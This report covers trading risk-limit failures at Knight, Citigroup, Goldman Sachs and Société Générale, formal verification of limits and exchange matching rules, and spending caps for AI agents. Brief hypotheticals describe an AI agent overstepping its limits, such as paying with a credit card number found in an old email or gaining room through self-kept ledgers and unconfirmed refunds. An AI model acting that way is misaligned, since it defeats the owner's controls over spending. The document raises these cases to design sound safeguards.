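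*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses Knight to illustrate how risk can be divided into three parts: how likely a failure is, how likely the failure is to cause harm, and how severe the harm is. A position limit mainly reduces the severity. The paper also calculates that the update had a 98 percent chance of failing, but it does this by treating the actual loss as if it were the average loss, and one accident can't show how often Knight's updates failed.

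Preventing the fault would have required other controls. The SEC named three that might have worked: a second person checking the servers, a system for monitoring the e-mails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws similar lessons and adds automated rollback, in which software restores the previous version when something goes wrong. At Knight, automated rollback could have repeated the staff's mistake faster. Rollback is safe only if everything that communicates with the software still works with the old version. Restoring an earlier version of an AI agent could cause the same problem if other programs now send it instructions in a new format.

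### Earlier warnings

Knight had lost money to erroneous orders before. One weekend in October 2011, it tested its disaster recovery plans with made-up data. When trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to the disaster recovery checklist. These were reasonable ways to prevent the same accident, but Knight didn't broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC concluded that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly".

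The test data and Power Peg failures had little in common technically, so fixing one could not have prevented the other. But both left Knight with trades it didn't want, and a limit on the firm's total position could have contained either loss without anyone predicting the cause. The limit would have had to be low, since one set to protect the whole firm might have allowed a $7.5 million loss.

Knight's formal reviews also missed the gap. When the market access rule took effect in 2011, staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. Starting from existing controls makes it easy to overlook missing ones, and staff didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON couldn't block an order.

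Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete. It didn't cover the market-making desk until July 2012, although the desk had recently made erroneous trades. In March, the chief executive had signed the required annual certification, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed.

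Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) announced that October. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether its capital limits were automatically linked to the entry of orders.

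## How have limits failed when they were in place?

Knight's position limit failed because it wasn't connected to the router. A connected limit can still fail if someone overrides it, switches it off or gives it false figures. Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Société Générale each lost money in one of these ways.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks.

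The FCA set out what happened next in its 2024 penalty notice.

1. The trader checked the order in a field that normally multiplied the units by the price of the index. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. That was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.
2. At 8:56 a.m., a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft limits, and chose to override them without reading the rest of the list.
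3. The hard limits canceled 58 of the orders. A second window showed that the other 291 were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".
4. The orders went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day.
5. At 9:07, the trader looked at a risk report, expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, and found a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader canceled the basket three minutes later, after several attempts.

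Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, at about $100 million a minute. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million.

Citigroup's controls blocked $248 billion of orders according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, or $255 billion according to the FCA's press release. The smaller figure counts only the orders blocked by the two hard limits in the order system. The larger one adds $7 billion of orders that the next system refused because data was missing or the local market was closed for the holiday.

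| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Two hard limits cancel orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The next system refuses orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain active until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

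### Why no hard limit stopped the whole basket

The two hard limits applied to each stock separately. The trader could sell up to $2 billion or 200 million shares of any one company. The $444 billion was spread over 349 stocks, an average of less than $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed.

The only limit on the basket as a whole was a soft one of $100 million. The order exceeded it, but because the price feed was down, the warning message was only that the software couldn't find the basket's value. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read that message.

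Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never added it to the European version of the software. Both regulators concluded that the hard limit would have stopped the order. That assumes it would have had the basket's total value, which the soft limit lacked. This seems likely, since the second window displayed a total, but a limit would be safer if it blocked any order whose value it couldn't calculate.

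In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had clicked through a warning about price limits and explained that traders saw it frequently because of data problems. That same year, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in the region had good reasons for overriding soft limits. Clicking through warnings becomes a habit when most of them turn out not to matter, and the bank wasn't collecting the information that would have revealed such a habit.

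Fewer and clearer warnings would help. One typing error produced 711 warnings, when a single line comparing the basket's value with its limit would have been more informative. But the trader also accepted the second window, which showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so better warning design can't fully replace a hard limit.

The teams that were supposed to notice the error also failed to act on alerts in time. One team received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and didn't pass them on. It was covering for colleagues on leave, and spent the time calling trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

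Filtering reduced the number of alerts, but it also removed the important ones. Ranking alerts by the money at stake would have put these orders near the top. Citigroup had recognized the need for such a ranking after another incident in 2018. The two regulators fined the subsidiary almost £62 million in total.

### Goldman Sachs lifts the blocks

When a trader overrides a warning, one order or basket gets through. When someone switches off the control, so does everything that follows.

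In August 2013, Goldman Sachs installed software to match its customers' options orders with its own. The bank's orders were supposed to stay inside the matching system until a suitable customer order arrived. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error had turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. On August 20, Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour.

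Goldman's circuit breakers blocked outgoing orders when the system sent messages too quickly, but an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, lifted the blocks. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* says that staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward.

The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the Goldman employee believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. The SEC found that Goldman hadn't properly explained its circuit breaker policies to the people responsible for them. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) adds that the employee didn't have the options traders' authorization, and that nobody had told Mission Control about the new system, which Goldman had switched on the day before.

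A high message rate can mean a malfunctioning program or just a busy market. The employee didn't know about the new software, so he or she had less reason to suspect a malfunction. The orders' prices would have been a better clue, but Goldman's price checks were much looser before the market opened. The SEC concluded that the checks Goldman used during regular hours would have caught thousands of the $1 orders.

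About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the open. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges canceled or repriced many of the trades under their rules for obvious errors, which reduced its loss to about $38 million. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. If an AI agent buys the wrong thing, its owner usually has no similar rule for canceling or repricing the purchase.

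A firm can also remove a limit without meaning to. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff decided to switch off some checks in an order router because another system already ran them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. That May, the router generated about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and more than a million in all. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because the bank's monitoring depended on alerts from the disabled check. A firm can find this kind of fault by regularly sending test orders that its checks should reject.

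A limit can also fail while in force if the firm raises it when it is exceeded. Credit Suisse did this with its limit for Archegos, and JPMorgan did it with a limit for the London Whale's office.

### Kerviel's fictitious trades

Jérôme Kerviel traded at Société Générale, a large French bank. His job was to sell a type of option to the public and hedge the risk. His desk could have a net position of no more than €125 million. In January 2008, the bank discovered that he had bought about €49 billion of stock index futures, nearly 400 times the limit.

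Société Générale's internal report, *Mission Green* (2008), describes how Jérôme Kerviel got around the bank's trading limits. The bank had an interest in finding that his managers hadn't known, but the report is still very critical of them.

Kerviel's main method was to enter fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones. To use invented figures, suppose he bought €1 billion of futures and then recorded a fictitious sale of €950 million. His gross position would appear to be €1.95 billion, but the desk's limit applied to his net position, which would appear to be €50 million, well within the limit. Société Générale had no control for detecting positions with a high face value.

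He usually chose trades with a start date far in the future. The two sides customarily confirm such trades only a few days before they start, so he had time to cancel each one and replace it with another. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades of this kind.

He also had to hide his profits, since large gains would have made people ask about the positions behind them. In March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of about 2.3 million shares of a solar company at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. This created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million without changing his position. The inspectors found 115 of these pairs. He also entered accounting adjustments that temporarily canceled his earnings, and removed them before the month-end check.

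| Date | Hidden position in index futures |
|---|---|
| Late March 2007 | €5.5 billion |
| June 30, 2007 | €28 billion, betting on a fall |
| October 31, 2007 | €30 billion, betting on a fall |
| January 18, 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise |

By the end of 2007, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, had made a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. In January 2008 the bank took three days to sell the position he had built that month, and lost €6.4 billion on it. After subtracting the 2007 profit, the overall loss was €4.9 billion.

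Throughout this period the limit worked correctly on the reported figures, but those figures left out Kerviel's hidden position. His manager regularly checked the desk's net position. In October 2007, the risk department noticed when the desk went €10 million over its limit because Kerviel had left a few shares unhedged. Kerviel answered the department's email himself, and a week later his hidden position reached €30 billion.

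### Why the inquiries stopped

According to Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, Kerviel's trades set off 93 alerts, and staff were too ready to accept his explanations.

When an employee asked about a strange trade, Kerviel usually canceled or changed it. That resolved the discrepancy, which was the employee's task, so the inquiry ended. He lied about what the trades were for and supported his story with seven forged emails. He also varied the fictitious trades so that different departments dealt with them, which made it harder for any one person to see a pattern.

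The inspectors found few cases in which support staff had broken the bank's procedures. But staff rarely looked further than the procedures required, and they reported anomalies, even very large ones, to their superiors only when a procedure called for it. In April and May 2007, managers learned of discrepancies in Kerviel's accounts that he had explained inconsistently, and did nothing. In November, the futures exchange Eurex asked the bank why he had bought about €1.2 billion of German index futures within two hours. The bank's reply relied on Kerviel's own explanation.

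He also had no direct manager for two and a half months in early 2007, when he began to build the largest positions. He approved his own main earnings figures for March. His next manager had no experience of supervising traders.

The accounting firm PwC found that Société Générale's control departments hadn't kept pace with its trading, according to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reports that the bank had received a warning about its controls the year before.

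The bank eventually found the fraud through a different measure, the capital it had to hold in case its trading partners defaulted. A fictitious sale reduces the net market position, but it also creates a claim on the supposed buyer. As his hidden position grew, Kerviel needed more fictitious sales to offset it, and these claims grew too. Keeping two measures low is much harder when a false entry that reduces one raises the other.

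The bank had formally separated trading from recordkeeping. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter the accounting adjustments, but the software also let traders enter them. The inspectors also found signs that an assistant whose job included checking Kerviel's trades may have helped him. The assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. The inspectors couldn't question the assistant and left the matter to the courts. The Risk.net article on the alerts reports that the bank found no evidence of an accomplice.

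Barings, a British bank, hadn't separated trading from the recording and settling of trades, even on paper. Nick Leeson ran both in Singapore and hid his losses in an error account until they bankrupted the bank in 1995.

### Why people need a way past some limits

Making every limit hard would obstruct some legitimate trades, because a firm sometimes needs to make trades that look like mistakes. The client's order on May 2 left Citigroup with more than $1 billion of exposure to hedge. If the $100 million limit on each basket had been hard, hedging the full exposure would have taken at least 11 baskets. The bank would have carried the risk for longer, and the trader would have had more chances to type something in the wrong field.

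A hard limit can work as intended on each order and still cause a loss if the orders are safe only as a pair. In May 2018, a client of Citigroup wanted to move about 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, divided it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, just before the closing auction. They didn't see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

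Limits also need to change with the market. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the share price moved by more than 5 percent after the order arrived. When the pandemic made prices more volatile in March 2020, the bank raised the threshold to 15 percent to avoid suspending many ordinary orders. The change was sensible, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the $444 billion basket, the looser control suspended only eight orders. The bank restored the 5 percent threshold four days later.

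A workable arrangement is to set the hard limit above any plausible legitimate order and use a soft limit for orders that are merely unusual. Citigroup moved in this direction after the incident by giving the European desk a $4 billion hard limit on baskets and cutting the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the $580 million basket would have been within that limit, and only the soft limit on baskets would have flagged the total.

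The override therefore has to make someone think. The FCA believes a good warning gives traders a chance to pause and review the order. The software could require a trader to type in the total value, or to get a colleague's approval if the order is more than ten times the soft limit. The colleague should work out the intended size from the client's request, because a second person who reads the same faulty screen may make the same mistake, as happened at Citibank in 2020. These steps are practical only if overrides are rare.

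### Who should raise a limit, and who should supply its data

The person who wants the trade shouldn't be able to raise the limit alone. Citigroup required a committee to approve any change to the limits in one of its derivatives systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order size without approval. Only 31 were increases. The traders didn't know they needed permission, and the software accepted the changes without it. If the software had blocked each change until the committee approved it, traders who didn't know the rule couldn't have broken it.

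Giving an independent person the power to lift a block isn't enough. The Goldman employee who lifted the blocks worked in a monitoring unit outside the options trading group, but he didn't know what had changed the day before. Whoever can lift a block needs to know why it was triggered and should have to record the reason, and the permission should expire automatically.

A trader shouldn't be able to edit the figures used to enforce his limit. Kerviel could hide a position from his own bank's records, but not from the exchange, which had a record of what he had bought and collected margin on it. The inspectors thought a close analysis of the bank's cash flows might have exposed him. An AI agent's spending cap should likewise be based on bills from the cloud provider and the bank, not on a ledger the agent maintains.

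Offsetting entries need particular care because they create room under a limit. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 cap has spent $900 and records that a supplier will refund $500. If the payment software subtracts the refund at once, the agent can spend another $600. If it does and the refund never arrives, it will have spent $1,500. The software should subtract the refund only after the money arrives, just as a bank could refuse to count a hedge until the other side confirms it.

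## Can risk checks and trading rules be proved correct?

Engineers can test a risk check by sending it orders, but they can try only some of the possible sequences. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification for every sequence, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The proof for a position limit at a trading firm's gateway is short enough to give in full.

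### A small proof

As before, let *H* be the number of shares the firm holds, *B* the number it has open orders to buy, and *L* its limit. The claim is that *H* + *B* never exceeds *L*. Suppose only three kinds of event can change these numbers.

| Event | What changes | New total |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway accepts an order for *q* shares, which it does only if *H* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L* | *B* rises by *q* | *H* + *B* + *q*, which the gateway has just checked |
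| The exchange fills *f* shares | *H* rises by *f* and *B* falls by *f* | *H* + *B*, as before |
| The exchange confirms that it has canceled *c* shares | *B* falls by *c* | *H* + *B* − *c*, which is lower |

If the total is within the limit before one of these events, it is also within the limit afterward. The firm starts with no shares and no orders, so the total is within the limit at the start, after the first event, after the second, and so on, for any number of events in any order.

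Writing out the proof also shows that it assumes that the exchange never fills more shares than the firm ordered and that the list of events is complete. If a company splits its stock two for one, a firm that held 600 shares will hold 1,200 without placing an order. Adding stock splits to the list breaks the proof unless the gateway also doubles the limit.

The claim is also too weak, because a gateway that refuses every order satisfies it. To rule that out, the specification has to require the gateway to accept an order if and only if *H* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L*.

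### Two gateways, one limit

The proof treats checking an order and recording it as a single step, which may not be true if the firm runs two gateways that share one record of the total. Suppose the limit is 1,000 shares and the total is 800. Both gateways could read the total as 800 and each approve an order for 200 shares, bringing the total to 1,200.

1. Gateway 1 receives an order for 200 shares and reads the total, 800.
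2. Gateway 2 receives an order for 150 shares and also reads 800.
3. Gateway 1 calculates 1,000, sends its order and records a total of 1,000.
4. Gateway 2 calculates 950, sends its order and records a total of 950.

The true total is now 1,150, which is over the limit. The record is also wrong, so either gateway would accept another order for 50.

Each gateway checked that *R* + *q* ≤ *L*, where *R* is the total it had read. The proof requires that *H* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L* when the gateway sends the order. The check guarantees this only if the total has not risen since the gateway read it.

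One remedy is to lock the record so that the second gateway can't read it until the first has finished. The original proof then works, but the gateways have to wait for each other. The firm could instead give one gateway a limit of 600 and the other a limit of 400. Each gateway keeps its own total within its limit, so together they can't exceed 1,000, and they never have to communicate. But the second gateway will refuse an order for 500 even when the firm holds nothing.

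A company that runs many copies of an AI agent faces the same choice. The copies can share one budget and wait for one another, or each can have a fixed part of it, as in Ye and Tan's rule for delegated budgets.

### A limit in dollars

Suppose the firm limits the value of its position to $50,000 instead of counting shares. It holds or has ordered 900 shares at $50, for a total of $45,000. If the price rises to $60, the position is worth $54,000 and the firm is over its limit without placing another order.

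The table of events now needs a row for price changes, and the proof fails at that row. Better gateway code can't fix the proof, because the gateway can reject an order but can't prevent a price rise. An engineer can still prove a weaker property.

- No order that the gateway accepts takes the position over the limit at the latest price. This remains true after a price rise, but the position may already be over the limit.
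- If the gateway accepts an order only when the position would stay within the limit after a 20 percent rise, the position stays within the limit until the price has risen more than 20 percent since the last accepted order. At $50 a share, this allows 833 shares instead of 1,000.
- If the limit applies to money paid and each order states the highest price the firm will pay, the gateway can reserve that amount. Later price changes then make no difference.

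The 20 percent rule is a small example of a guarantee relative to a world model, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. The guarantee depends on the assumption that prices won't rise faster than the gateway can react.

### The UBS dark pool

Formal verification has had more attention at trading venues, the exchanges and private markets that match buy and sell orders. One well-documented example followed a regulatory settlement in January 2015, when UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million over its American dark pool, a private market that doesn't display its orders. UBS neither admitted nor denied the findings.

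The SEC (2015) found that UBS's dark pool had accepted orders priced in fractions of a cent, which the rules prohibited. A buyer could bid $10.001 and trade ahead of everyone who had bid $10.00, paying only $1 more on 1,000 shares. UBS had offered this order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders, without properly disclosing it to its other customers. ThinkAdvisor's *UBS's Dark Pool Was Shady* (2015) quotes the finding that the pool accepted hundreds of millions of these orders between May 2008 and March 2011. UBS had also built a feature that kept some orders from trading with those firms. Only orders placed through UBS's own algorithms could use it, and UBS took about 30 months to tell all its customers about it.

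Aesthetic Integration, a London company now called Imandra after its main product, used the case to demonstrate that product. According to GlobalTrading's *With Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore, Co-Founders of Aesthetic Integration*, Passmore had been researching the safety of autopilot software and Ignatovich had been running a trading desk around the time of Knight's accident. The software takes a model of a design and a property the design should have, then looks for a proof that the property always holds or for a counterexample.

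*Case Study* (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015) models the dark pool in about 800 lines of code, based on the description UBS filed with the SEC in June 2015. One of its properties is meant to expose hidden restrictions like the shield. It compares two situations that match on every factor the filing lists as a reason to keep two orders apart. If the orders trade in only one situation, an unlisted factor must have made the difference.

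They had planned to check the issues that the SEC had raised, but while building the model they found a different problem, in how the filing ranked orders. The pool accepted ordinary orders and "conditional indications", which signal that a trader may be willing to trade. Suppose three buyers all bid $10. (The figures are invented.)

| Order | Type | Shares | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 2,000 | 10:00:02 |
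| B | Conditional | 8,000 | 10:00:02 |
| C | Conditional | 5,000 | 10:00:01 |

A ranks above B because an ordinary order has priority over a conditional one with the same price and time. B ranks above C because conditional orders at the same price rank by size before time. But C ranks above A because C arrived earlier, so the ranking is circular. If software sorted orders by these rules, the result could depend on which pair it compared first.

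A ranking is transitive if A also ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C. In a notebook that Imandra published, the tool took 0.042 seconds to find three trading orders that broke this rule. Ignatovich and Passmore argued that the flaw would be almost impossible to find in records of completed trades.

The analysis shows only that UBS's published rules were unclear or contradictory, not that the dark pool ranked any customer's order wrongly. Ignatovich and Passmore hadn't seen UBS's code or consulted the bank, and the SEC hadn't fined UBS for the problem they found. The circle also depends on how they read the filing. For an ordinary order and a conditional one at the same price, UBS stated only what happens if they arrive at the same time. Ignatovich and Passmore inferred that otherwise the earlier one wins, which is a natural reading. They also had an interest in finding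 a flaw, since they were selling Imandra and had entered the analysis in a competition run by UBS, which they won.

A proof about the filing also wouldn't have revealed what the SEC penalized, because UBS had run features that its earlier filings didn't fully describe. Finding such omissions requires comparing the description with the running system. Imandra proposed that IEX, an American trading venue, do this by running a formal version of its design on each day's trading data and reporting any differences to the SEC.

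### Checking an exchange against a proved program

*Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, by Passmore and Ignatovich (2017), set out open problems in the field. A group connected with the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai has worked on one part of the field, the rules for matching buyers with sellers. The researchers write their proofs in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step.

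*Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2019) points out that regulators' guidelines usually don't specify a matching program completely and may not be consistent. Suppose two buyers bid $10 and $6 for one share each, and two sellers ask $8 and $4. An exchange can arrange two trades by matching the $10 bid with the $8 ask and the $6 bid with the $4 ask. At a single price it can arrange only one, because two trades would require a price of at most $6 to suit both buyers and at least $8 to suit both sellers. An exchange therefore couldn't follow a rulebook that required both the largest number of trades and a single price.

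*The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (Garg and Sarswat, 2022) studied continuous trading, in which an exchange matches each order as it arrives. It required three properties.

- After the exchange has processed an order, no remaining buyer and seller could still trade with each other.
- An order with a better price trades first, and the earlier order goes first if the prices are equal.
- The exchange doesn't create, lose or alter orders. If a buyer wants 500 shares and gets 200, an order for exactly 300 remains.

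The last property includes what the small proof assumed about fills. Garg and Sarswat proved that any two programs with these three properties will match the same buyers with the same sellers, in the same quantities, at every step. They also wrote a matching program and proved that it has all three properties, so the properties can't contradict one another.

A regulator can therefore check a real exchange without seeing its code. Coq can convert the proved program into one that runs on an ordinary computer. The regulator can give that program the exchange's log of orders and compare the resulting trades with the exchange's. If they differ, either the exchange has broken one of the three rules or the log is wrong.

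Garg, Raja and colleagues did the same in *Double Auctions* (2024) for call auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a while and then matches them all at once. Their work took about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of Coq. The rules of a call auction determine how many shares each order trades, which is enough for a checker to work, even though they don't determine which buyer trades with which seller.

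Both groups tried their checkers on data from a real exchange.

| Type of trading | Data | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | About 31,000 instructions in two stocks | One stock |
| Call auction | One day's orders in 100 stocks | Three stocks |

In continuous trading, the mismatch arose because the log listed an order's cancellation before the order. In each of the three call-auction cases, the exchange did not match an order to sell at any price. The raw log also contained an update to each of these orders that had the auction's exact final price and its time to the microsecond. Garg and colleagues thought it very unlikely that traders had sent these updates, and suspected that the exchange's software had generated them. When they removed the sell orders from the data, the mismatches disappeared.

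The checkers therefore found oddities in the records, but no confirmed violation. The call-auction result may reflect an exchange rule that the researchers didn't know about. A regulator would still want to know about the result, and ordinary tests might easily have missed three orders across a hundred stocks.

The method is also becoming fast enough for busy markets. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) reduced the time for ten million randomly generated orders from a few days to under two minutes. The checkers don't yet handle some kinds of order, such as "iceberg" orders, which display only part of their size.

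A spending cap would suit this kind of checker well. If the rule is to accept a request exactly when it fits under the cap, the log of requests and payments is enough to determine what each decision should have been. The owner of an AI agent could replay the log each night through a version of the check that has been proved correct, and investigate any decision that differed. This would reveal a faulty check, but too late to stop a payment it had wrongly approved.

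### How much of this covers risk checks?

The proofs described above cover venue rules much more thoroughly than risk checks. *Grant Olney Passmore on Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, an account of an early talk, lists six layers of financial software, from venues at the bottom up to inventory and collateral management. At the time, Passmore's company had worked mainly on venues, probably because exchanges publish their matching rules, while firms keep their risk checks private. A position limit involves simpler arithmetic than an auction, but the numbers come from several systems whose records may conflict.

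*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example and comes closer to a risk check. It used a language model to translate ordinary code into a formal model, which Imandra's software then analyzed. All eight authors work for Imandra, which sells the tool.

One of their examples was a small program for netting, which replaces the many debts among a group of firms with a single amount that each firm owes or receives. The net amounts had to add up to zero, and netting couldn't increase any firm's exposure. The tool found that the program could break both rules. It accepted trades with negative amounts, which could increase a firm's exposure, and rounding errors meant that the net amounts didn't always add up to exactly zero. The tool then proved that the corrected program followed both rules.

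Both mistakes could easily occur in a budget for an AI agent. If the payment software accepts a request for −$500, it lowers the recorded total by $500, and the agent can then overspend by that amount. Rounding errors arise because computers usually store decimal fractions only approximately. In many programming languages, three charges of $0.10 add up to slightly more than $0.30, so a check could refuse the third charge under a cap of exactly $0.30. Counting in whole cents, or in whole millionths of a dollar for cheap model calls, avoids the problem.

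In another example, the tool found that two harmless features could conflict. Under the London Stock Exchange's rules, an order due to expire during an auction must remain until the exchange has matched the auction's orders. The program therefore delayed the expiry until one tick of its clock after the auction's scheduled end. But another feature could extend the auction by one tick, so that the order expired at the same moment the auction ended. Imandra had written the program itself, based on an extended version of the exchange's rules, so this isn't evidence of a fault at the exchange.

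Lin and colleagues also compared their tool with five language models working alone, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The models averaged between 0.53 and 0.60 on a scale where the tool scored 1. The tool was certain to score 1 because its own answers were used as the answer key. The scores therefore measure how far the models' answers differed from the tool's, and aren't an independent test of either.

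Spending limits in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, resemble an AI resource cap more closely. Under ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, an owner can give another account an allowance, the most it may transfer from the owner's balance. The contract subtracts each transfer from the allowance. Ethereum processes transactions one at a time, so the contract checks each transfer against what remains after the previous one.

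An allowance can still fail when the owner changes it. Suppose the owner lowers it from 100 tokens to 50. If the spender sees the change coming and takes 100 tokens before it goes through, the spender can then take another 50 under the new allowance, for a total of 150. An engineer could correctly prove that no transfer exceeds the current allowance, but that proof would not show that the total stays within the limit the owner wanted.

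Authorization languages, in which companies write rules about who may do what, fit an authority matrix better than a budget. A rule like "a manager may approve an invoice of up to $25,000" depends only on the request and the person making it. A monthly budget also depends on everything the manager has already approved. The language can compare that total with a limit, but another system usually has to supply the total, so proving that the language applies its rules correctly doesn't prove that the total is up to date. Moon and Varshney's proof about the software layer around an AI model is closer to what is needed for a cap, because it covers every request the interface allows.

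### What a proof leaves open

A proof can show that software follows a rule, but people still have to decide whether the rule is right. For example, Ignatovich and Passmore tried to prove that, of two otherwise similar orders, the one with the more aggressive price always trades first. Imandra found a counterexample caused by a setting that lets customers choose not to trade in certain conditions. The dark pool was doing what those customers had asked, so the mistake was in the property rather than the design. Similarly, if an owner types $50,000 instead of $5,000 as an agent's cap, a check that has been proved correct will enforce $50,000.

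A check with provably correct arithmetic can also fail because its inputs are wrong. If a check had relied on the faulty price of −1 in Citigroup's software, it would have valued every basket below zero and accepted all of them.

Proofs about code also depend on other code. When Garg and Sarswat made their matching program faster, they used a data structure from Coq's standard library and found serious gaps in its specification, which they had to fill with their own proofs. The auction checkers rely on unproved scripts to prepare the logs. CodeLogician's proofs are about a language model's translation of a program, so a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the original.

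The check must also cover every route by which an order or payment can leave. A proof about the official payment service doesn't restrict an AI agent that finds a company credit card number in an old email. Engineers can list the routes and remove the agent's access to the unchecked ones, but a proof about one program can't show that the whole system has no unchecked routes left. At Knight, a check proved to enforce the 33 Account's $2 million limit would have made no difference, because the router could send orders without going through it. If every order leaving the router had been required to pass that check, the old program would still have started, but the limit would have stopped it almost at once.

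## What happens when such limits are put on AI agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, apart from one long test with real money. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, now sells a service with such limits. The clearest result is that when a company runs many agents at once, a limit on each agent does little to limit what they do together.

### Fifty purchasing agents

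*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, counting only the money it couldn't get back by undoing the purchases. The agents are simple random processes, not language models.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. Ordinarily the agents act independently and place about 25 orders a day in total. Then a supplier warns of higher prices, which makes every agent a hundred times as likely to buy during the next 50 steps and adds about 125 orders. A typical order is worth $15,000, and the company recovers 75 percent of an order's value on average, leaving about $3,750 of exposure.

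With only the individual limits in place, the company went over its tolerance in all 300 runs, although every order was within the rules. The overrun grew with the number of agents.

| Agents | Average exposure with individual limits | Multiple of the $250,000 tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | Below 1 |
| 50 | $600,000 | 2.4 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | 48 |

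The last figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet grew, and each new agent got its own $50,000 limit. Twenty times as many agents produced twenty times as much exposure because nothing connected their limits. A company could easily make this mistake, since copying an agent along with its limit takes no effort and nobody has to approve a larger total.

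### Reserve, confirm, cancel

Mohammadi's remedy is to have software outside the agents charge a shared account before each order goes out. The charge is 52 percent of the order's value, because 95 percent of orders in the simulation lose no more than that. The charge is in effect a value-at-risk figure for a single purchase. The software handles each order in up to three steps.

1. Reserve. The software calculates the charge and checks it against the budgets of the agent, the larger job the agent is working on, and the company. If the charge fits within all three, the software sets that amount aside in each. It checks and records in a single step, so two agents can't claim the same room.
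2. Confirm. When the order goes through, the charge moves from reserved to committed. If the confirmation arrives twice, the software counts it once.
3. Cancel. If the order falls through, the software releases the charge. It also returns room to the budget if the company later gets its money back.

Suppose the company has already committed $220,000 of its $250,000 budget. (These figures are invented, and the table shows only the company's own account.)

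| Event | Reserved | Committed | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $220,000 | $30,000 |
| Agent A reserves room for a $40,000 order | $20,800 | $220,000 | $9,200 |
| Agent B asks to place a $20,000 order, and the software refuses | $20,800 | $220,000 | $9,200 |
| Agent A's supplier has no stock, so the software cancels the reservation | $0 | $220,000 | $30,000 |
| Agent B asks again and reserves room | $10,400 | $220,000 | $19,600 |
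| Agent B's order goes through | $0 | $230,400 | $19,600 |

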